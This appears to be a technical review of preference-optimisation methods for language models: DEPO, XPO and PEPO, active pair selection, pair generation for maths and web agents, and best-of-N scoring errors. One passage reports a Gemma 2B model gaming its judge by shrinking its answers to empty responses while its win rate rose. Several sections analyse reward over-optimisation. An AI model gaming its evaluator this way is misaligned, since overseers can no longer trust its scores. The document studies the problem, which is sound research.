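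XPO and SELM apply the same pressure to a response however often similar responses have already appeared in comparisons. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a model may then abandon a promising type of response after only a few unfavourable labels. Their method, DEPO, computes the uncertainty of each pair from past comparisons, using the formula √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). The features come from the last layer of the reference model, averaged over the tokens of the response and compressed to 512 numbers. The practical version adds this term to the quantity that training maximises:

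α · sum of σ( β log[π_θ(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] + b )

Here y′ is a response from a recent copy of the policy, and b is the uncertainty multiplied by a scaling factor.

As published, this term raises the probability of y′, while XPO's term lowers the probability of ỹ. The bonus b is constant during each update, so it changes only how strongly DEPO raises the probability of y′. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, so a positive b strengthens this effect only if the implicit reward of y′ has fallen below −b/2. In practice, DEPO therefore mainly counteracts drops in a response's probability that are based on little evidence.

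DEPO's bound on the total shortfall, measured in win rates, grows with √T, again assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d features. A second bound adapts to the data. Its exploration term is proportional to √(dT/γ) instead of d√T, where γ is the smallest average variation between paired responses in any feature direction. However, DEPO's assumptions limit the length of each feature difference to 1, so the variation over all d directions adds up to at most 1 and γ cannot exceed 1/d. This makes √(dT/γ) at least d√T, so the adaptive bound is never better than the ordinary one, apart from logarithmic factors.

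### Measured gains

The table shows results after three rounds. POPO is an earlier method whose bonus does not depend on past coverage. The SELM results are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 22.19% | 7.46 |
| Zephyr 7B | SELM | 24.25% | 7.61 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 33.17% | 8.18 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SELM | 34.67% | 8.25 |
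| Llama 3 8B SFT | DPO | 36.14% | 8.29 |
| Llama 3 8B SFT | XPO | 38.23% | 8.21 |
| Llama 3 8B SFT | POPO | 40.13% | 8.38 |
| Llama 3 8B SFT | DEPO | 41.56% | 8.45 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SELM took a clear lead over DPO only in the third round. After two rounds, it was slightly behind, with 21.84% against 22.12% for Zephyr and 33.53% against 33.91% for Llama, although it was already ahead on MT-Bench. The comparison was fair to DPO because the developers tuned the training settings for DPO and reused them for SELM. A very small α gave almost the same results as DPO, and a large one made SELM less effective.

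DEPO had the largest gain, and its pairs covered more varied features. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on one measure of how evenly the pairs spread over the 512 feature directions, compared with 0.75 for XPO and 0.73 for DPO. The MT-Bench differences are too small to mean much, since the reported variation is 0.34 to 0.41 points. The reward scores are also noisy. On AlpacaEval prompts, DPO's average reward was −0.02, while DEPO's was 0.66 in the main experiment but 0.21 in another test that appears to use the same settings.

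A programming test gives better evidence because the labels come from running the programs, so no reward model can bias them. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones when trained with DEPO, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% with DPO. On hard problems, the difference was only one point. XPO beat DPO by less than one point at every difficulty level.

### Why fixed data calls for pessimism

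With fixed data, a mistake about an uncertain response is never corrected. In the earlier example, response B's reward might be as high as 0.9, but if it is actually −0.1, no later comparison will reveal the error and the model will keep writing B. A is the sensible choice because its reward is at least 0.55. Judging responses by the low end of their plausible range of rewards is called pessimism.

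Pessimism also has a statistical justification. Training for an estimated reward favours responses whose rewards are overestimated, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where there is little data. Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract the uncertainty from the estimated reward. They prove that the trained policy then falls short of any other policy by no more than a multiple of the uncertainty about that other policy's responses. Matching a good policy thus requires data on the responses that policy would write, but not on everything other policies might write.

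Pessimism adds a margin to the DPO loss. If Γ is the uncertainty of a response, the loss for a pair becomes:

L = −log σ( implicit reward gap + Γ(chosen) − Γ(rejected) )

At the start of training, a pair normally has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. If the chosen response is more uncertain than the rejected one by one unit, the weight drops to 0.27, so the model moves less towards the uncertain response. If the rejected response is more uncertain by the same amount, the weight rises to 0.73.

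Xie and colleagues note that another method from the same period uses a bonus like XPO's with the sign reversed, for training on fixed data. The reversed bonus raises the probability of responses in the dataset. In the example with two compared responses, it favours the policy that gives them probabilities of 60% and 30% over the one that gives them 2% and 1%. Ge and colleagues' extra term, which raised the probability of chosen responses in tool-calling data, works similarly.

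A method can combine optimism in collecting data with pessimism in training. Nan and colleagues sample some responses from a policy chosen to expose poorly covered comparisons, but their training loss also favours keeping the model's own recent responses likely. They report that a practical version of this method beat the alternatives they tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

### What an offline pipeline can use

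The optimistic terms in XPO, SELM and DEPO are meant for repeated rounds. With a single batch, a term like XPO's would move probability towards responses that no one will check.

A developer can still explore when generating and selecting candidates. The matrix Σ depends on the features of the paired responses but not on their labels, so the developer can choose a whole batch before labelling any of it. After generating a pool, the developer would pick the most uncertain pair, add its feature difference to Σ, recalculate the uncertainties and repeat. The developer would then have the chosen pairs labelled and train on them with ordinary or pessimistic DPO. This procedure extrapolates from the theory, since the DEPO experiments used the bonus only in repeated rounds.

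The value of a batch of uncertain or unusual responses depends on how they are labelled. A person or an answer checker can reveal that an unusual response is good, but a fixed reward model can only extrapolate from existing comparisons, and its scores are probably least reliable for unusual responses. As a partial safeguard, Xiong and colleagues describe training five reward models and subtracting a multiple of the variance between their scores from the average. A response then needs consistently high scores to rank first.

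Pairing responses from different versions of the model can easily add variety, but it did not help DEPO. After three rounds, the win rate was 92.5% and the average reward was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, compared with 91.7% and −2.63 when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the original reference policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mixed pairs were too easy to tell apart. Xie and colleagues favour mixed pairs for XPO on theoretical grounds, because taking both responses from the current policy can stop the method from exploring when β is small.

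### Choosing prompts before generating responses

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so some methods first select the most useful prompts. *OPTune* (2024) ranks prompts by the reward of their current responses and generates new responses only for the lowest-scoring prompts. These prompts seem to have the most room for improvement, but some may score badly because they are impossible to answer well.

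*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DOTA, which estimates how much each preference pair would change the current model, as measured by the size of its gradient. A large gradient suggests that the model has not yet learned the preference. Calculating the gradient exactly would require running both the current model and the reference policy. The two stay close during online training, so DOTA leaves out the reference policy and estimates the gradient's size from the current model's probabilities for the two responses. It works in repeated rounds and generates responses for only a small part of the prompt set.

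DOTA cut computation to about a third without lowering performance on 13 tasks, in tests with Llama 3 8B and two Qwen 3 models of 4 and 1.7 billion parameters. Using a random third of the prompts would save about as much computation, so DOTA's selection rule is useful only if it outperforms a random subset of the same size. A large gradient is also an imperfect sign of a useful pair, because a mislabelled pair produces one too.

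### Active selection against random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random selection of pairs with a version of active preference learning, which Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. This version first selects the prompts on which the model's output is most uncertain, measured by the average of −log π(y|x) over several sampled responses. For those prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. If the labeller disagrees with the model about such a pair, the model has a large error to correct.

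The experiments applied online DPO to four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each dataset had 10,000 examples and covered harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions. Active and random selection used the same number of labels and training steps, and most results are averages of three runs. The judges included a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), a safety model (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. In each run, the same judge labelled the training pairs and measured the win rate against the SFT model. Oh and colleagues also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check for any loss of general ability.

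Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 published comparisons. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but with GPT-5 judges, random selection was ahead in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. The table shows a few of the results, with changes in benchmark accuracy given in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
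|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 ± 4.68 | −0.36 ± 0.23 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Instructions | Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
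| Instructions | Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 45.9% | 53.4% | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |

Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle of selection and training (181 seconds compared with 9), partly because it involved generating and scoring a larger pool of candidates. The overhead would be smaller for a developer who had already generated such a pool for best-of-N selection.

The clearest case for active selection is Gemma 2B on harmlessness, where it avoided the large losses of general ability that random selection produced with two judges. Oh and colleagues attribute those losses to individual runs that collapsed. With the Beaver judge, random selection gave a mean change of −9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90. Three runs would produce these figures if one lost about 28 points and the others lost almost nothing, so the difference between active and random selection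 with this judge may come from a single failed run.

This protection was not reliable. On general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, Llama 3.2 3B collapsed after active selection but not after random selection. With the Skywork judge, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods.

Some of these models had learned to exploit the judge, which better pairs cannot fix. In one example with Gemma 2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet the win rate rose above 70% because the judge preferred empty answers.

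Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the model's own samples are already varied and informative. The selection rule may also be at fault, because it favours pairs with large implicit reward gaps, while evenly matched responses provide more information when labels are noisy. The study tested only this rule, not rules that select for varied features, and only on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

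## How are comparisons generated for reasoning and agent tasks?

When a program can check the final answer, developers usually sample several solutions to each problem and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. Each pair needs both a success and a failure on the same problem, so the hardest and easiest problems tend to drop out of the data. Tree search can find pairs that differ at a single step, but these have not clearly outperformed whole-solution pairs on maths when the two methods use similar amounts of compute. For web-research agents, DPO on complete trajectories has raised a fine-tuned model's score by a few points, while the gains from online reinforcement learning have ranged from almost nothing to 16 points.

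### Getting a success and a failure

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p. N independent samples all succeed with probability p^N and all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of getting at least one of each is:

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

If the model solves a problem with probability p = 0.05, 8 samples all fail 66% of the time, so they provide a pair 34% of the time. With 64 samples, they provide a pair 96% of the time. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a problem that the model solves 95% of the time is equally unlikely to provide a pair for a given number of samples.

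| Chance of the rarer outcome | 8 samples | 30 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 83% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 34% | 79% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 26% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 6% |

*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, a developer needs 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 attempts on average to get both a success and a failure. That is 3 attempts for p = 0.5, about 20 for p = 0.05 and about 100 for p = 0.01. Which outcome is missing depends on the model. In the agent experiments of *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), the difficulty with a 2-billion-parameter model was groups of attempts that all failed, and with 9- and 35-billion-parameter models it was groups that all succeeded.

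Drawing a fixed number of samples per problem therefore changes the mix of problems in the comparison data. If the model solves a third of the problems 1% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 99% of the time, then with 8 samples each, about 87% of the problems that provide a pair come from the middle third. *DART-Math* (2024) found a similar loss of hard problems in MetaMathQA, a public dataset whose developers sampled solutions and kept the correct ones. Problems from the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, made up a 51% smaller share of MetaMathQA than of the original problems.

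One remedy is to draw more samples for the problems that need them. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples each problem twice, retries the unsolved ones 10 times, and retries those still unsolved 100 times. This is enough for fine-tuning on correct solutions, but a developer who needs pairs would also have to retry problems whose samples were all correct. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) gives every problem a few samples, estimates its success rate, and divides the remaining samples so that as many problems as possible get a correct answer.

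Li and colleagues also account for how much the model can learn from each problem. They multiply the formula above by p(1 − p)², an estimate of how much one training update raises the success rate. This factor is largest at p = 1/3 and close to zero for nearly impossible problems, which keeps them from using up the sampling budget. Without increasing the total number of samples, this method gave some hard problems as many as 93 samples. Average scores rose by 2 to 4 points, and equal allocation needed about twice the computing to match them. These experiments used online reinforcement learning. Developers could allocate samples the same way for offline DPO, but the gain is unknown.

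A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails in every sample. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, took maths problems that four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters had failed in all of six samples. They then ran each model six more times, always choosing the most probable next token, and altered one internal activation in five of the runs. These runs solved 10% to 23% of the problems. Ordinary sampling might have done as well, since a model that solves a problem in 5% of samples has a 74% chance of failing six times in a row, and then a 26% chance of solving it in six more samples. Either way, developers who discard every problem that the model fails in a few samples lose some that it can solve.

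### Pairing whole solutions

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, and the researchers sorted them into correct and incorrect by checking them against the known answers. They then made 10 pairs per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and kept 55,000 to 60,000 pairs after filtering. The trained model wrote the solutions for the next round.

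The researchers added the human-written solution to the set of correct solutions to keep hard problems in the data. They also raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 after the second round to keep finding failures as the model improved. Raising the temperature did not always produce enough failures. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer made mistakes on many questions.

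A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so 30 guesses would almost always include both right and wrong answers, and the solution labelled "correct" might contain no sound reasoning. Accuracy on ARC still rose from 77.8% to 86.7% over three rounds.

The table gives accuracy on the two maths datasets. The "extra term" in the loss directly raises the probability of the chosen solutions. Ge and colleagues later used a similar term for tool calls.

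| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with extra term, round 1 | 73.1% | 17.7% |
| Round 1 with twice as many pairs | 74.8% | – |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – |

Ordinary DPO and the first round with the extra term used the same pairs, so the 11-point difference on GSM8K comes from the loss alone. Without the extra term, the chosen solutions became less likely during training.

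Doubling the number of pairs from the first model helped less than a second round with fresh solutions, which suggests that the second round's gain did not come only from having more pairs. The comparison does not fully control for compute, though, because the second round generated another 30 solutions per problem, while the doubled set apparently reused the first 30.

### Searching for the step that matters

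A wrong solution may contain many good steps, and training on whole solutions lowers their probability along with that of the mistake. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, instead compare alternative next steps after the same beginning. (They are not the developers of XPO.) The method builds a tree in which each branch is a possible step of up to 64 tokens:

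1. Selection: starting from the problem, the search follows the step with the highest value of Q + c · p · √N_parent / (1 + N_step). Q is the step's estimated value, p is the probability that the model writes it, reduced for long steps, and the two Ns count earlier visits. The constant c sets how much the search explores.
2. Expansion: where the explored path ends, the model proposes new steps, five at the start of a solution and three later on. The search continues until it reaches an answer or the length limit.
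3. Evaluation: a correct final answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an unfinished solution 0. To this the method adds the probability the model itself gives to the solution being correct so far. A step's reward is the change in this total.
4. Backup: the search updates the value of every step on the path. The new value is the step's own reward plus the discounted average value of the steps that follow, weighted by visits.
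5. Pair extraction: among the alternatives that follow the same beginning, the highest-valued step becomes the chosen response and the lowest-valued one the rejected response.

Suppose the search has visited step A three times and step B once. A has a value of 0.40 and a probability of 0.6, while B has a value of 0.35 and a probability of 0.4. With c = 1, A scores 0.40 + 0.6 · 2/4 = 0.70 and B scores 0.35 + 0.4 · 2/2 = 0.75, so the search tries B next. Visit counts also soften the training labels. If the search visited the chosen step three times as often as the rejected one, the target is 75% instead of 100%.

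The model needs to see the correct answer to check the steps reliably. Its self-evaluation ranked a right MATH solution above a wrong one 77% of the time when it could see the answer, but only 48% of the time when it couldn't, which is no better than chance.

Xie and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model that had already been trained on about 540,000 maths and coding problems. They compared search with whole-solution sampling that had a similar computing budget, used the same kinds of scores, and drew fresh samples from the current model, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the search.

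| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 54.1% |
| Whole solutions, current model | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% | 63.1% |
| Tree search, initial model only | 79.9% | 31.9% | 70.8% | 68.5% |
| Tree search, current model | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| Tree search with reference solutions | 81.8% | 34.7% | – | – |

The search had no clear advantage over the whole-solution method on maths, scoring one point higher on GSM8K and slightly lower on MATH. It did much better on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, although fine-tuning directly on that dataset's answers reached 79.3%. The best maths scores came from adding reference solutions to the search, which raised the accuracy of the training signal from 81% to 98%. The whole-solution method did not use these solutions, so the search's higher scores reflect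 the extra information.

Building all the trees with the initial model, as offline DPO requires, lowered scores by less than a point on both maths sets but by about 6 points on the other two. The offline run also used less than half as much of the training data for those two, so stale samples may not explain the whole drop.

The arithmetic scores are now mainly of historical interest, since a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters solved 84% of GSM8K problems with a single sample in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The search was also slow, taking about two minutes per problem, or 30 days on one A100 GPU for the 24,000 maths problems. Xie and colleagues usually stopped after 30% of the problems.

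### Pairs that differ by one token

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, applies the same idea to single tokens. Its method, pivotal token search, estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point in a solution by sampling many completions from that point. It splits the solution in two and keeps dividing any part over which this chance changes sharply, until it finds the token responsible. The text before that token becomes the prompt, and the pair consists of one token that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. The developers used only questions that the model answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions.

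These tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, two ways of clearing fractions from an equation are equally valid, but the model succeeds more often with one of them. The pair therefore teaches the model to use methods it can carry out reliably.

Training on about 250,000 of these pairs raised the MATH score from 77.1% to 80.5%. Training on about 850,000 whole-response pairs, labelled by GPT-4o, raised it only to 77.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 47.3% before DPO, 53.6% with token pairs, 52.4% with whole responses and 56.1% with both. The two datasets had different prompts, writers and labels, so these results cannot show how much of the difference in scores came from the search for pivotal tokens.

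In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens at which the chance of success drops by clearly more than 10 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to grade-school problems, new attempts that started just before the first such token succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 23% for attempts that started just after it. Single-token DPO helped less where the model had given the harmful token a probability close to 1 than where it had spread the probability over several tokens.

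To find these tokens, Ko and colleagues generated 64 completions after every token, which took 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 combinations of model and problem, or about 2.5 GPU-hours each. Phi-4's method uses less compute because it skips any stretch over which the chance of success barely changes, but it can miss a drop and a recovery that cancel out.

### Comparing different strategies

Repeated samples from one prompt may all use the same approach. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (CU-DPO; Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) uses eight prompts that each ask for a different approach, such as working backwards, using algebra or checking each step, and generates one solution from each prompt. A 7-billion-parameter LLM judge scores the solutions from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence, so two solutions can form a pair even if both are right or both are wrong.

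The first training stage pairs the best of each problem's eight solutions with each of the other seven, which gave 3,150 pairs from 450 problems. For the second stage, the model revises solutions that scored below 0.4, and the stated aim is to compare versions that use the same strategy. This stage added 2,680 pairs, but 74% of them contain two original solutions. Each strategy has only one original solution per problem, so those pairs must compare different strategies, which makes the two stages less distinct than described.

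On 150 test problems from DeepMath, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 64.2% before training and 65.3% after DPO with simple right-or-wrong labels. It scored 66.1% after the first stage of CU-DPO and 69.8% after both stages. The first stage added about three correct answers, and most of the improvement came from the second stage. All seven models tested improved by 5 to 6 points on average across three such test sets, so the overall gain is probably real.

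The results support the whole procedure more than the use of different strategies. The published comparisons do not include eight solutions sampled from a single prompt and then scored, revised and paired in the same way. With one sample per strategy, the best solution may also have been best by chance.

### Agents that search the web

An agent's response is a trajectory, which is a sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results that ends in an answer. *OffSeeker* first generated 66,000 questions by having language models explore links between obscure people, places and organisations on the web. In a sample of these questions, a strong model needed 11 tool calls on average. *OffSeeker* then used 33,000 trajectories from proprietary models to fine-tune an agent based on Qwen3-8B, and sampled several trajectories per question from that agent.

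An LLM evaluator scored these trajectories for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. The developers paired each of the top two with each of the bottom two, giving four pairs per question, and dropped pairs with equal scores, which left about 21,000. This broader version of best-against-worst pairing can use questions on which every attempt failed, but the chosen trajectory is then just a failure that scored higher. Because the pairs compare whole trajectories, training also makes useful searches within rejected trajectories less likely.

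The table compares the agent with systems trained by online reinforcement learning (RL). GAIA tests general research with tools, BrowseComp and its Chinese version test the ability to find obscure facts, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert questions from many fields.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, fine-tuned | 47.6% | 24.2% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
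| OffSeeker 8B, after DPO | 51.5% | 26.6% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| WebExplorer 8B, after RL | 47.6% | 31.8% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, fine-tuned | 66.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% | 23.9% |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, after RL | 74.1% | 44.1% | 35.3% | 30.6% |

OffSeeker had reached most of its final performance by the end of fine-tuning, before DPO. DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points on the six benchmarks tested, and the largest gain, on GAIA, is about four questions out of 103. WebExplorer, a model of the same size, scored higher than OffSeeker on three of the benchmarks and lower on the other three.

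RL raised WebSailor-v2's scores by 7 to 16 points, far more than DPO raised OffSeeker's. But it made almost no difference to DeepDive, a 9-billion-parameter agent, on either version of BrowseComp. These systems had different starting models and data, so we cannot tell from these results how much RL would have improved OffSeeker.

The developers estimate that 50 steps of online RL would cost about $350 in search fees. They list offline training at zero, but this excludes the searches needed to create the data. At 11 calls each, the 33,000 fine-tuning trajectories alone would involve about 370,000 tool calls, which would cost about $370 if all were searches at the quoted price of $1 per thousand. Reusing the data for further training runs would add no search fees.

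The published results do not compare the two-by-two pairing rule with other rules, or with training longer on good trajectories alone. They show that DPO improved the agent, but not how much the choice of pairs contributed.

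## How far can the scorers and measurements be trusted?

A typical scorer can find better responses in a pool, but the scores of the selected responses exaggerate how much better they are. With some kinds of scoring error, a larger pool leads to a worse choice. The same errors can distort experiments, because any judge that shares the scorer's mistakes will overrate a model trained on the scorer's labels.

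### How selection magnifies errors

Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an error, and these are independent standard normal variables. Scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best of 8 scores averages 1.42 × 1.41 = 2.01 above the mean. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of this is real. The expected true quality is the score, measured from the average, multiplied by:

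Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here that fraction is a half, so the selected response is actually only 1.01 above average. A perfect scorer would have selected one 1.42 above average.

| Candidates | Apparent gain | True gain | Gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 2.75 |

This scorer would order a random pair of responses correctly 75% of the time. That is close to the 73% accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ranking model on summaries, although the human labels in that test were noisy too. The scorer's accuracy depends heavily on the pair. Given 8 responses, it would order the best and worst correctly about 96% of the time, but the top two only about 65% of the time. Strict selection of good responses therefore leaves the pairs that the scorer labels least accurately.

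### When a larger pool stops helping

In the example above, true quality keeps rising with the number of candidates. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward eventually fell, and they point out that independent, normally distributed errors cannot cause a fall.

A rare but large scoring error can determine which response is selected. Suppose a scorer is perfect except that 1% of responses, of average quality, contain something that makes it give them a huge score. Choosing the top-scoring response will then pick one of these whenever the pool contains any.

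| Candidates | Pools with a false winner | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 1.31 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.23 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.37 |

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, best-of-N can get worse with a larger N only if the curve of average true quality against score percentile turns downward near the top. The position of the turn determines which pool sizes are at risk. In the example, the curve rises to the 99th percentile and then drops to the average.

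When errors are heavy-tailed, large errors are common enough to produce most of the highest scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting ever higher scores eventually brings true quality back to the average. If the errors instead have tails lighter than an exponential distribution's and quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit.

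Errors can also cause trouble without heavy tails if their size depends on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right and wrong answers whose scores both follow normal distributions. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, accuracy first rises with N and then falls. The turning point is roughly:

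N* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

The formula estimates how many candidates it takes for the best wrong answer's score to catch up with the best right answer's. If right answers score 1 point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, it takes about 7 candidates. With a gap of 2 points and the same standard deviations, it takes about 3,000. These estimates give only the scale of the problem.

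A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post behind Kwa and colleagues' paper, shows that a scorer can become less useful by becoming more accurate on extreme responses. Suppose quality is standard normal, and the scorer's error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one point of average quality and is zero for all others. The highest scores then nearly always go to ordinary responses with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, the true quality of the selected responses approaches 1, not 0 as the comment says, because the ordinary responses with the highest scores also tend to be the best of them. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every response, quality would keep rising.

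The evidence about real scorers is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but not that they are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. Gui and colleagues tested real candidate pools on tasks with checkable answers and found few failures among the highest-scoring candidates, all of them in code generation. Xiao and colleagues' chat results also improved with more candidates, up to about 200, once they stopped using the worst response as the rejected one.

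### Over-optimisation in DPO itself

DPO can over-optimise even when people label every pair. It has no separate reward model to exploit, but it learns its implicit rewards from a limited number of labelled pairs, and training can push the policy towards responses for which those rewards are wrong.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimisation in models trained to write TL;DR summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence from the reference policy increased, win rates rose and then fell. Some runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest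 showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning:

win rate ≈ d(a − b·log d), where a and b are fitted constants

A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results support the rise and fall more than this exact formula.

The peak comes at different times in different experiments. Xiong and colleagues found that their best DPO model could come after two or three passes through the data, and that the lowest validation loss did not identify it. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards was a good guide to win rate. A developer therefore has to generate responses from several checkpoints and have them judged.

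### Trusting only what several models agree on

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a pessimistic method called PEPO. It works in three steps:

1. Split the preference pairs into separate subsets of equal size.
2. Train a model on each subset with a DPO loss that has a small added margin. The models share the same frozen base and differ only in small adapters, so they need little extra memory.
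3. For each possible response, take the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, then rescale these values to add up to one.

Suppose two models give responses A, B and C these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Lowest | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Combined policy | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Neither model ranks A first, but the combined policy does because both models give it a fairly high probability. The full method also corrects for differences in the scale of the models' implicit rewards. Statistical rejection sampling can draw from this policy exactly. Model 1 writes a response, and the procedure accepts it with a probability equal to the lower of the two models' probabilities for that response, divided by model 1's. The acceptance rate is 75% for A, 20% for B and 100% for C, or 50% overall. In the main experiments,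 Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the models one token at a time.

PEPO's guarantee compares it with any chosen policy π* and requires the data to cover only that policy's responses. For one prompt, the measure of coverage is:

C* = Σ π*(y)² / π_data(y)

where π_data is the distribution that produced the compared responses. If π* always writes a response that makes up 10% of the data, C* is 10. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst value for any policy. If some other response makes up only a millionth of the data, that value is at least a million, even if π* never writes the response.

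Earlier pessimistic methods had similar guarantees but required knowledge of π_data, or of a policy that π_data covers well. Developers usually lack this information for public datasets such as UltraFeedback, which include responses from proprietary models. PEPO doesn't require this information, but it can't make up for good responses that are missing from the data.

The proof treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a finite table. Its error bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses, so it guarantees nothing useful for a language model. The theory also requires many more models than the experiments used. For one prompt, 20 responses and 95% confidence, its formula gives 32 models, but 3 worked best in Barla and colleagues' simulation with 20 responses.

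The experiments are therefore the main evidence. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off when it used two or three models. The table compares PEPO on AlpacaEval 2 with two earlier pessimistic methods. χ²PO penalises leaving the reference policy more strongly than DPO does, and SFT+DPO adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

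| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

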